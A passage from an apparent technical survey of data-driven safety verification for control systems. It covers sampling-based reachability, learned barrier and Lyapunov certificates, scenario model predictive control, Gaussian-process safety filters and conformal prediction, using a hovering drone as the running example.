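Sometimes an engineer knows the limits of the uncertain quantities but has no probability distribution for them. For this case, Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, draw random values within the limits, simulate the system, and take the convex hull of the endpoints (the smallest convex set that contains them). Almost any sampling distribution will do, because the aim is to find the possible states regardless of how likely each one is.

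A different sample would produce a different hull, so Lew and Pavone treat the hull as a random set. They prove that the hull converges with probability one to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the sample grows. The main condition is that every open region containing a reachable state has a positive probability of receiving an endpoint.

The proof uses two facts about the growing hull. It stays inside the convex hull of the reachable set, because every simulated endpoint is reachable. It also eventually reaches any open region that overlaps the convex hull of the reachable set, because independent draws keep landing near every reachable state.

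The hull of a finite sample may include unreachable places between separate groups of endpoints, such as the mast in the earlier example. It may also leave out reachable states. If the reachable set is convex, the hull always lies inside it and can miss dangerous states near the edge. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which these omissions shrink.

The risk that a new endpoint falls outside the convex hull of N sampled endpoints can shrink very slowly as N grows when there are many state variables. The new endpoint falls outside exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1 endpoints. The average risk therefore equals the expected share of the N + 1 endpoints that are corners, by the leave-one-out argument. If 1,000 endpoints come from a normal distribution in 12 dimensions, more than half are corners, so more than half of new endpoints would fall outside the hull.

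To speed up convergence, Lew and Pavone adjust each sampled starting state, parameter and disturbance in the direction that pushes the endpoint outwards. In their tests, the hull covered more of the true volume after a single adjustment than with random sampling alone. The adjusted endpoints are no longer independent draws from the original distribution, so the scenario theorems don't apply to the hull. An engineer who has a distribution could still certify the hull with a holdout test.

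Lew and Pavone used 100 samples and one adjustment to plan a route around obstacles for a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables and uncertain mass. Planning took 0.875 seconds. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee the route is safe for every possible set of parameters, because their theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

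## Can sampled data yield barrier and Lyapunov certificates?

Unlike a reachable set, a barrier certificate proves safety without tracking where trajectories go. It is a function of the state whose values prove that trajectories from the initial set never enter the unsafe set. Suppose the closed loop moves from state x to state f(x) in one step. A function B is a barrier certificate if

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
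- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state.

The barrier function's value starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can't reach a state where it is positive. A Lyapunov function V proves stability in a similar way. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state except the target.

For example, suppose there are no gusts or camera errors, and the controller corrects a tenth of the drone's offset p in one direction at each image. Then f(p) = 0.9p. The function V(p) = p² falls by 0.19p² at each step, so it is a Lyapunov function. The function B(p) = p² − 0.25 is a barrier certificate, proving that a drone starting within half a metre of its target never drifts a full metre away.

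When the equations of motion are known polynomials, engineers can search for a polynomial certificate by convex optimization. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. If f is unknown, engineers can check the third condition only where they have observed the system, so they have to replace "every state" with a sample of states or trajectories.

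### Sampling states and adding a margin

Let B be a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as products of the state variables. For an observed pair (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), the change B(f(xᵢ)) − B(xᵢ) is linear in the weights, even though f is unknown. The engineer can therefore choose the weights with a convex scenario program that minimizes η, the largest change at any sampled state. With confidence 1 − β, the change exceeds the optimal value η\* in at most a fraction ε of states, but a barrier certificate allows no exceptions.

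Sampling alone may never eliminate constraint violations. In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) give an example that amounts to finding the largest x that is no greater than any number between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but the sampled solution is the smallest number drawn, which is above 0 with probability one. They show, however, that the sampled solution can't violate the constraint by much if the constraint changes smoothly.

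Suppose the change g(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x) has Lipschitz constant L, and that g(z) > η\* + Lr at some state z. Then g exceeds η\* at every state within a distance r of z. Let κ(r) be the smallest probability that the sampling distribution gives to any ball of radius r. If κ(r) > ε, the ball around z alone contains too many violations, which contradicts the scenario theorem. Hence

B(f(x)) − B(x) ≤ η\* + Lr at every state.

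If η\* ≤ −Lr, the third condition holds everywhere, so the claim no longer includes the risk level ε, only the confidence 1 − β.

This margin causes a problem at any equilibrium, where f(x) = x, because B doesn't change there and so η\* can't be negative. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) describes a method by Ameneh Nejati and colleagues that avoids this by limiting the claim to T steps. The method lets B rise by up to c per step and requires each sampled change to be at most c − Lr. If B is at most γ on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set, and γ + cT < λ, no trajectory that starts in the initial set can reach the unsafe set within T steps.

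A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, so this allowance doesn't apply. In the one-direction example, g has L = 0.38 for offsets up to one metre. With r = 1 cm, the margin is 0.0038, and V falls by that much only when the drone is more than 14 cm from its target. The data could show that the drone gets close to the target, but not that it settles there.

The sample size grows exponentially with the number of state variables n. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues explain that the number of separate balls of radius r that fit into the state space grows like r⁻ⁿ. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so κ(r) shrinks like rⁿ, whatever the sampling distribution. Suppose the engineer samples uniformly from a box, measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, and can afford an r of one tenth of a side. A ball around a corner then has probability 10⁻ⁿ. For ten design variables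 and β = 10⁻⁶, she needs:

| State variables | Required ε | Sampled states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 3,260 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | about 327,000 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | about 33 million |
| 12, as for the drone | 10⁻¹² | about 33 trillion |

Samari and colleagues note that placing the samples on a grid removes β as well, but a grid also grows exponentially.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, used sampled states for systems with random disturbances. For these systems, the barrier function B only needs to not increase on average, and the certificate bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Zamani (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, used this approach to verify that a room's temperature stays in a comfortable range for a limited time.

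These methods don't need the equations of motion, but they do need constants such as L. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on stochastic systems, including later versions that use wait-and-judge bounds to save samples. Its own method assumes instead that the engineer knows the dynamics but not the disturbance distribution. If an estimated L is too low, the claim about every state no longer follows, as with Alsmeier and colleagues' network certificate.

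### Sampling whole trajectories

Rickard and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by making a weaker claim. They treat a whole trajectory of T steps as one scenario and bound the probability that the certificate fails on a new trajectory. The certificate is a neural network B that is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Any increase in B over one step must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. If this holds at every step, the trajectory can't reach the unsafe set within T steps.

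The training procedure keeps a list of trajectories, which is empty at first:

1. Train the network on the initial and unsafe sets alone. These two conditions don't involve f, so this step uses no trajectories.
2. Find the listed trajectory that breaks the rise limit by the most, and compute the adjustment to the weights that would reduce its violation.
3. Compute the same adjustment for every trajectory that does at least as badly. If one of these adjustments points at least 90 degrees away from the first, apply it and add its trajectory to the list. Otherwise apply the first adjustment.
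4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the worst violation stops shrinking.

As in Pick-to-Learn, the length k of the list determines the bound, although the formula is a slightly looser version of ε(k). But this procedure builds the list during a single training run. If some trajectories still break the limit at the end of the run, an outer loop discards the trajectories on the list, trains again on the rest and counts all discarded trajectories in k.

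They also trained certificates for reaching a goal region, a task for which engineers might otherwise use a Lyapunov function. Here the certificate has to fall by a minimum amount at every step until the trajectory arrives. With N = 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, the average bounds over five repetitions were:

| Task | State variables | Bound with a certificate | Bound from counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
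| Reach a goal | 2 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Avoid an unsafe region | 2 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Do both | 2 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Avoid an unsafe region | 8 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Avoid a region that some trajectories enter | 2 | 38.7% | 3.8% |

A bound of 1.9% corresponds to a list of only one or two trajectories. Training took 0.28 seconds for that eight-variable system but more than two hours for the two-variable safety task. Trajectories in the two-variable system move towards the unsafe region before turning away, so the outer loop discarded more of them. In the last row, about 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe. The state-sampling method can't handle such a system, because no valid certificate exists for the whole initial set.

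The right-hand column comes from binomial tail inversion, which needs no certificate and took seconds to compute. An engineer who only wants to know the probability of a safe run should therefore count failures. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate mainly as a step towards designing controllers.

A holdout test might have given a tighter bound even for the certificate itself. If the network had trained on 500 trajectories and then passed the other 500, its bound would have been 2.3%, lower than those in the first three rows. Neither kind of bound covers the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, which Rickard and colleagues check only at a finite set of points they consider dense enough.

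In continuous time, B could rise too fast between two measurements. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) add a margin for this in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*. The rate of change of B is its gradient multiplied by the system's velocity. Let M_B and M_f be the largest sizes of the gradient and the velocity, and L_B and L_f their Lipschitz constants. Between measurements at most τ apart, the state moves by at most M_f τ. The velocity can therefore change by L_f M_f τ and the gradient by L_B M_f τ, so the rate of change of B can vary by at most

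τ M_f (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Tightening the rise limit by this amount makes the bound valid for the whole continuous trajectory. The engineer again needs Lipschitz constants, but only to cover the gaps in time between measurements. Halving those gaps takes twice as many measurements per trajectory, regardless of the number of state variables.

They compared their method with that of Nejati and colleagues on a jet engine model with two state variables, with β = 0.01. Sampling states used 257,149 state pairs, took 85 minutes, and certified safety from every initial state. Sampling trajectories used 1,000 trajectories, took about six minutes, and gave a risk bound of 1.5%. Each trajectory contains many states, so the two sample sizes are not directly comparable. For a system with four state variables, they calculated that even 10¹⁹ state pairs would give practically no confidence. In discrete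 time, 1,000 trajectories of a similar system gave a bound of 2.0% with β = 10⁻⁵.

### Training only the last layer

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) return to sampling states, but without a Lipschitz margin. They assume the engineer knows the equations of motion, including the random noise. Their certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial set and at least M on the unsafe set, and falls on average everywhere outside the goal and unsafe sets. Because V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches M is at most 1/M. The system therefore reaches the goal before the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/M.

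The output of their network is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer. If the engineer trains the network and then freezes everything except these last weights, V is linear in them, and so is its average rate of change, because differentiation and averaging preserve sums. Each sampled state then gives linear constraints on the weights and on M, and maximizing M is a linear scenario program. Without this step, every pretrained network they tried violated a condition at one or more of the sampled states.

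The number of samples depends on the number of last-layer weights, which was 16 or 64, not on the number of state variables. With a million samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the conditions held at all but 0.013% of states for a system with ten variables. The program took 94 seconds and gave a value of M corresponding to a 99.9994% probability of success.

That probability follows only if the conditions also hold in the remaining 0.013%. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out violations there. As with guarantees for single steps, every trajectory might pass through these violations. In the ten-variable example, each variable ranges from −100 to 100, and the initial set is a box with sides of length 10. Given how they distributed their samples, a shell of violations 37 units thick around the initial set would fit within the 0.013%. The shell would extend as far as the goal,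 so a trajectory could travel from the initial set to the goal entirely inside it. In the two-variable version, the shell could be only 0.15 units thick, but every trajectory would still have to cross it. The theorem doesn't imply that such shells are likely, but it gives no upper bound on the probability that a trajectory enters a region where the conditions fail.

The same paper presents a method that enforces the conditions everywhere. It divides the state space into cells and calculates limits on V and on its average rate of change that hold throughout each cell. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations, so a loss of zero proves that V is a valid certificate. During training, the method splits cells that still show violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably. The two methods compare as follows on versions of one system with different numbers of variables,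 although they ran on different computers:

| State variables | Cells | Time with cells | Time with a million samples | States possibly in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

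The last column applies only to sampling. The cell method proved a 95% probability of success in each case it completed. It can also train the controller together with the certificate. Kong and colleagues did this in about 23 hours for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft.

### Letting the certificate rise for a few steps

An ordinary barrier certificate may never rise, even briefly. A k-inductive one may rise by up to s in a single step, provided that it is no higher after k steps than before them. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use these conditions:

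- B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set, and B(x) > (k − 1)s on the unsafe set.
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + s wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)s.
- After k steps, B is no higher than B(x), wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

Along a trajectory, B starts at or below zero and is at or below zero again after every k steps. In between, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most s each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)s. With k = 1, these are the ordinary barrier conditions.

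Wooding and colleagues don't know the equations of motion, but they assume a list that contains every term in them, so only the coefficients are unknown. Their main example has two state variables and six terms, such as e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁). Each observed step gives one linear equation for the coefficients of each variable, and a single noise-free trajectory of seven steps was enough to recover them exactly. They then trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 states and used a solver to search the whole state space for a violation. The solver found one, so they added 20 nearby points to the training data, and the second network passed.

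This network met the conditions for k = 2 but not for k = 1. An ordinary certificate might still exist, because Wooding and colleagues tested only this network against the ordinary conditions. The proof also assumes that trajectories stay in the region the solver searched. Some trajectories in this example leave that region, and the certificate covers them only until they leave. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that their solver-based approach still scales poorly to larger systems.

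With noisy measurements, the coefficients remain uncertain. Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, handle this by treating a whole model as one scenario. They update a prior distribution over the coefficients of a polynomial system with the measurements, then draw random models from the updated distribution. They construct a certificate from some of these models and test it on the others. A test model passes only if the conditions hold at every state in the certified set, so the guarantee can miss implausible models but not unexamined states. The holdout formula then bounds the share of models that fail. This bound applies to the real system only if the prior is right. It also assumes independent draws, which the sampling algorithm produces only approximately.

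### Which certificate suits which system?

The choice depends on what the engineer knows about the system:

| Method | What she must know | What she can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled states with a margin | Lipschitz constants and a lower limit on the probability of small balls | The conditions hold at every state, with confidence 1 − β |
| Sampled trajectories | Nothing about the equations in discrete time; Lipschitz constants in continuous time | The certificate holds along a new trajectory of the same length with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − β |
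| Last-layer training | The equations, including the noise | The conditions hold at all but a fraction ε of states, with confidence 1 − β |
| Training with cells | The equations, including the noise | The conditions hold at every state |
| k-inductive certificate from one trajectory | Every term that may appear in the equations, and noise-free data | The conditions hold at every state |
| Sampled models | The polynomial form of the equations and a correct prior | The conditions hold at every state in the certified set for all but a fraction ε of plausible models, with confidence 1 − β |

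The drone has 12 state variables, which is too many for state sampling with a margin and well above the five that the cell method has handled. Last-layer training could handle 12 but would not bound the risk of a flight. Sampled trajectories would bound that risk if the engineer can start many independent flights, which usually requires a simulator.

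## How do scenarios enter model predictive control with a learned model?

Engineers can use sampled trajectories to certify a finished controller, but they can also build sampling into the controller. In scenario model predictive control, the controller draws K disturbance sequences each time it replans and searches for a plan that keeps the system within its limits under all of them.

Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, study this method for linear systems. Let x₀ be the measured state and u₀, u₁, … the planned commands. Under each sampled sequence, the predicted states follow

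xᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢxᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ + wᵢ,

where the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ and the disturbance wᵢ come from the sample. The controller minimizes the average cost over the K predicted trajectories, and all their states must lie in a convex set. Each predicted state is a constant plus a weighted sum of the commands, so this is a convex scenario program.

One fixed plan has to suit all K futures, even though the real controller will be able to react as the disturbances arrive. Optimizing a feedback gain on the state would account for this but make the program nonconvex. *Sample Truncation for Scenario Approach to Closed-loop Chance Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Sartipizadeh and Açıkmeşe, 2018) instead uses disturbance feedback, in which each command is a constant plus a weighted sum of the earlier disturbances. The program stays convex, but for a ten-step plan with four motor commands and three wind components,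 the number of variables rises from 40 to 580. To reduce computation during operation, the paper selects the most extreme samples beforehand and tightens the limits to make up for the samples left out.

### Average violations over time

The convex scenario theorem covers one optimization, but the controller solves a new one at every step and carries out only the first command of each plan. Earlier methods required every plan to meet its chance constraint with high confidence, which made the controllers far more cautious than necessary. Schildbach and colleagues instead bound the average share of time steps at which the system breaks its limits.

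For this purpose, only the first predicted step matters. Let r be the support rank of the first-step limits, which is at most the number of commands applied at each step. For any measured state, the leave-one-out argument gives an expected violation probability of at most r/(K + 1) at the next step. The bound holds whatever happened earlier, so it also holds on average over all the states the system might have reached. If Mₜ is 1 when step t ends in a violation and 0 otherwise, then for a run of T steps

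E[(M₀ + … + M_{T−1})/T] ≤ r/(K + 1).

They also prove that the long-run share of violations stays below this bound with probability one. The length of the planning horizon doesn't appear in the formula. Neither does β, because the controller draws a new sample at every step and the average already accounts for unrepresentative ones. Strictly, the leave-one-out argument needs an objective that doesn't depend on the scenarios in the constraints. Schildbach and colleagues offer an alternative that meets this condition, which is to minimize the cost of a single nominal trajectory.

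Their example has two state variables, two commands and a five-step horizon. With r = 2, allowing violations in 10% of steps requires only K = 19 samples. Over 10,000 simulated steps, the system broke its limits 9.87% of the time. Earlier methods needed about 400 samples and produced violations in only about 0.05% of steps, so they lost performance by being safer than required. Removing 100 of 1,295 samples at each step barely changed the average cost but reduced its standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.42.

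For the hovering drone, four motor commands and a permitted share of 1% require K = 399. The drone may then spend an average of ten of its 1,000 time steps outside the one-metre zone. That could mean ten steps in every flight, or one flight in a hundred spent entirely outside. Limiting the risk of leaving the zone to 1% per flight in this way would take nearly 400,000 samples at every step. Schildbach and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as controlling room temperatures and limiting stress on wind turbine blades, where occasional violations do little harm.

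The proof also assumes that disturbances at different times are independent. Gusts last for many time steps, so a controller that sampled from the overall distribution of wind would underestimate the danger during a gust. It would have to sample the next wind conditional on the wind so far.

### Will there be a plan at the next step?

All of this assumes that the program has a solution at every step. Suppose a gust stronger than any sampled gust pushes the drone outwards when it is 5 cm from the edge of its zone. The motors may not be able to stop the drone in time, and then no plan satisfies the limits. A controller is recursively feasible if having a plan that satisfies the limits at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next.

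In ordinary predictive control, engineers usually prove that the optimization problem will still have a solution at the next step by reusing the old plan, dropping its first command and adding a safe one at the end. This proof fails when the controller draws fresh samples, because it checked the old plan only against the old disturbance sequences. Schildbach and colleagues therefore assume that a solution exists and suggest soft constraints where intuition doesn't support that assumption. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) had already added a variable for the amount of constraint violation, which the program keeps as small as possible. The program can then always return a plan, but the plan may leave the safe zone.

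Do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024), in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, also assume feasibility. They use a function h that is non-negative at safe states, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier. The controller must choose a command for which

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₜ)

in every sampled scenario, with γ between 0 and 1. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but only by a limited fraction of the remaining margin at each step.

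In a simulation, four drones had to swap positions without colliding. The six pairs of drones gave r = 6, so an average violation share of 5% required 119 scenarios. The drones swapped places without a collision under new disturbances, although the smallest value of h was only 0.0054. The guarantee is much weaker than this result, since a 5% share would permit an average of 4.5 violations over 90 steps, the length of a separate test in the paper. To limit the probability of any violation over those steps to 1%, the controller would need 53,999 scenarios at each step.

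### Scenarios from past prediction errors

Data-enabled predictive control plans directly from a recording of the system, without first fitting equations. If the system is linear and noise-free and the recording is varied enough, every trajectory of the system is a weighted sum of segments from that recording. The controller chooses the weights so that the sum matches the latest measurements and continues in the desired direction. Noise in the recording makes these predictions inaccurate.

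*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* builds scenarios from past prediction errors. The controller first runs for a while and stores the difference between each predicted output and the next measurement. To build a scenario, it then draws one stored error at random for each step of the horizon. The predicted outputs must stay within their limits once these errors are added. If consecutive errors are correlated, the engineer stores only every second or third error, or even fewer.

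The method was much better than the standard version at keeping simulated systems within their limits:

| System operating near its limits | Scenarios required by the paper's formula | Scenarios used | Violations, standard version | Violations, scenario version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747, linear model | 19,497 | 50 | 82 | 0 |
| Two water tanks, nonlinear | 3,797 | 20 | 397 | 40 |

The aircraft tracked its reference less closely because the controller kept it away from the limits. Tracking improved for the water tanks because the stored errors also corrected a systematic bias in the predictions.

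The formula uses ε = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁶ and the number of weights, which is 961 for the aircraft. With 50 scenarios, this version of the theorem gives no guarantee. Its proof also has a gap, because the objective includes an average over the sampled errors, so removing any scenario can change the plan.

A simpler argument avoids both problems. The aircraft has two outputs, each with an upper and a lower limit. If a plan's first step stays within these limits for 50 sampled errors, it can violate a limit for a new error only if that error is the largest or smallest of the 51 in one of the outputs. Each of these four possibilities has probability at most 1/51, so the expected violation probability at the first step is at most 4/51, or about 7.8%. The whole 20-step horizon has 80 such limits. This is the same as fitting a box in 40 dimensions, so about 1,400 scenarios would support the paper's original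 claim.

The paper's guarantee also covers only errors that the controller resamples from the 400 it has stored. If the controller used all 400 at the first step, the same argument would cover a new error from the same distribution, with an expected violation probability of at most 1%.

This assumption fails in the adaptive version, which continually replaces old errors with new ones as conditions change. That version still reduced violations from 97 to 11 in a test with changing noise and a simulated wind. To ensure that a plan always exists, the method lets the controller widen the output limits but penalizes it for doing so. If the penalty is large enough, the controller widens the limits only when no plan meets the original ones. The guarantee then applies to the wider limits.

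### Sampling whole models

A learned model's errors may persist from step to step. If it underestimates the drone's drag at high speed, it does so whenever the drone flies fast. Drawing an independent error for each step represents such errors poorly, so an engineer can instead treat a whole model as one scenario. If the models are linear, the planning problem can remain convex, as in *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022).

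Engineers often model nonlinear systems with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Once it has been fitted to measurements, functions drawn from it agree closely near the data and differ elsewhere. The controller draws several functions, predicts a trajectory with each, and looks for a plan that works for all of them.

If scenario theory applied here, it would bound the share of functions under the Gaussian process for which the plan fails. This bound is informative about the real drone only if the drone's dynamics are drawn from the same distribution. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reports that some existing guarantees make this assumption and also require a shrinking horizon, in which every plan ends at the same final time. Even when the assumption holds, ε is not a crash rate per flight, because there is only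 one real drone. If its dynamics are among the 1% of functions for which the plan fails, the plan may fail every time.

The convex theorem also doesn't apply, because a nonlinear model makes the predicted states nonlinear in the commands. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues avoid both difficulties with a different argument. They assume that the true function is smooth in a precise sense, with a known bound, but not that it is a random draw. They then draw enough functions that at least one is probably within η of the true function everywhere.

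Suppose one draw is this close with probability at least p. All N draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, so the calculation is the same as for the zero-failure test, with p in place of ε. Prajapat and colleagues calculate p from the data, the smoothness bound and η. Part of the calculation can itself fail, so they reserve half of β for it and require

N ≥ ln(2/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

With p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻³, this comes to about 7.6 million functions. The number grows very quickly as η shrinks, especially when the function has many inputs. The method was illustrated on a simulated car with up to 20 million functions.

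It is unknown which sampled function is close to the real system, so the controller keeps a safety margin around all the predicted trajectories. The margin covers the remaining model error η and a bounded disturbance, both of which can grow along the horizon. Any plan that respects these margins is safe for the real system if the sample contains a close function. The guarantee doesn't require an optimal plan, so it still holds if the solver finds only a local optimum, though performance may be worse.

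Prajapat and colleagues also prove recursive feasibility. They keep the original sample and, after each step, discard every function whose new predictions differ from its old ones by more than a close function's predictions could differ. The shifted plan still works for the remaining functions if the controller can keep the system inside a safe region at the end of the plan. With confidence 1 − β, the system then stays within its limits at all future times, whereas Schildbach and colleagues bound only the average share of violations.

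Planning with so many nonlinear models takes a lot of computation. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, solve a series of simpler approximations. They draw function values as the solver needs them and keep them consistent with earlier draws. They report computation times short enough for real-time use in two simulated examples.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a policy that learns over repeated episodes. The policy must keep its expected total cost below a limit under every sampled model, so that it is safe to use while it is still learning. The guarantee covers the average cost of an episode, so violations can still occur in individual episodes. They acknowledge that the guarantee can require many samples, and they use far fewer in practice.

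They also tested a version with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to predict the same system, on a remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. This version improved on the initial policy and stayed within its safety limit in all three repetitions, while a version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher collision costs during training. The proof covers Gaussian processes but not ensembles. Even if the real car behaved like another independent draw from the same distribution as five networks, it would be worse than all five with probability 1/6.

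### Safety filters for neural models

A predictive safety filter checks each command that a learning controller proposes. If no safe plan starts with that command, the filter replaces it with the nearest command for which a safe plan exists. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter, built from an ensemble of neural networks. The filter combines the members' predictions into one nominal trajectory, surrounded by ellipsoids that allow for noise and approximation errors, rather than treating each member as a scenario.

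An optimizer may find a plan that looks safe only because the networks are wrong about an unfamiliar region. The filter therefore allows plans only where the networks largely agree. At each state and command, it divides the variance due to noise by the total variance, which also includes the disagreement between the networks. The average of this ratio over the state variables must exceed a threshold. Agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right, so the theory requires the assumption that their bias is negligible wherever the ratio is high enough.

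In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 sampled trajectories. If we treat this as a holdout test with β = 10⁻⁶, at most 0.014% of trajectories leave the ellipsoids. This bound applies only to the one starting state and command sequence tested.

Frauenknecht and colleagues then used the filter during training on a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables. It allowed fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter, especially for the cart and the drone, and the controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. For these experiments they left out the allowance for approximation errors and made other simplifications. They say these changes break the formal guarantee, and that the filter's optimization converges too slowly for real-time use.

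## How does scenario theory compare with conformal prediction?

Vladimir Vovk and others introduced conformal prediction in machine learning in the late 1990s. It uses a model's errors on held-out data to build a set that contains a new observation with a stated probability. Control engineers now use it for many of the same tasks as scenario theory. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys its use for systems with learned components.

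### Scoring held-out flights

Suppose a neural network predicts the drone's path over a ten-second flight from its initial state and a wind measurement. The engineer wants to know how far the drone may stray from the prediction. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, works as follows:

1. Train the network on one set of flights, then freeze it.
2. Run it on n other flights, the calibration set, and give each flight a score. Here the score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions.
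3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new flight, draw a tube of radius q around the predicted path.

The tube contains the new path with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the new flight's score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, so it exceeds q with probability at most α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that this guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, but that a poor score makes the sets useless.

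The argument about ranks requires only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the flights doesn't change their joint probability distribution. I.i.d. flights are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the example of Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a marble and puts it back along with more of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely in later draws, yet the probability of a sequence depends only on how many marbles of each colour it contains.

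### The average and the individual calibration set

The probability 1 − α is an average over calibration sets as well as new flights. If an operator calibrates each of a thousand drones on its own flights, the expected share of errors across the fleet is at most α. But an engineer with one drone and one calibration set wants to know the probability that a new score exceeds her own threshold, which is the risk V. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with n = 100 and α = 5%, V exceeds 5% for 43.6% of calibration sets.

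In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk gives a calibration-conditional guarantee, which applies to the individual threshold. If r calibration scores lie above the threshold, then

Pⁿ{V > ε} ≤ B(n, ε, r),

with equality when the scores have a continuous distribution. The engineer fixes r in advance so that the right-hand side is at most β. The result has the same form as a scenario guarantee.

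This second guarantee needs i.i.d. data. Suppose a factory builds 1,376 drones, each with a fixed score different from all the others. It test-flies 1,375 of them, chosen at random, and uses their largest score as the limit for the last one. The last drone exceeds the limit with probability 1/1,376, which matches the averaged guarantee. But once the others have flown, the last drone's score is already determined, so its risk of exceeding the limit is either 0 or 1. The risk is therefore above 1% with probability 1/1,376, or about 0.0007, whereas the formula for 1,375 independent flights gives 10⁻⁶.

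Both guarantees still average over new flights, so the tube may fail mostly in gusty weather. The engineer can calibrate calm and gusty flights separately, and Vovk shows that each category then gets its own averaged guarantee. But the engineer can't extend this to every individual wind measurement. Vovk proved that if a method guarantees coverage of 1 − ε at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then at almost every input that has probability zero on its own, its intervals are infinitely long with probability at least 1 − ε.

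### A quantile is a one-variable scenario program

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos established the formal link between the two theories in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the calibration scores, and consider the program

minimize q subject to Rᵢ ≤ q for all but the r largest scores.

The conformal threshold is the solution of a scenario program with one variable, whose only support constraint is always the largest remaining score. Discarding the r largest scores one at a time is therefore batch removal with d = 1. Every discarded score exceeds all later thresholds, which is the condition for the batch-removal bound to be exact. The risk then follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r, with mean (r + 1)/(n + 1). Scenario theory thus reproduces conformal prediction's averaged guarantee from the mean of this distribution and its calibration-conditional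 guarantee from the whole distribution.

Suppose the engineer has n = 3,260 calibration flights and wants a risk of at most 1% with β = 10⁻⁶. In conformal prediction, she finds the largest r with B(3260, 0.01, r) ≤ 10⁻⁶, which is 9, and takes the 3,251st smallest score. In scenario optimization, she minimizes q, removes the flight with the largest score, and repeats until she has removed nine flights. The binomial tail for d = 1 and nine removals is again B(3260, 0.01, 9), and the solution is the same score.

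The usual conformal recipe with α = 1% gives a different threshold:

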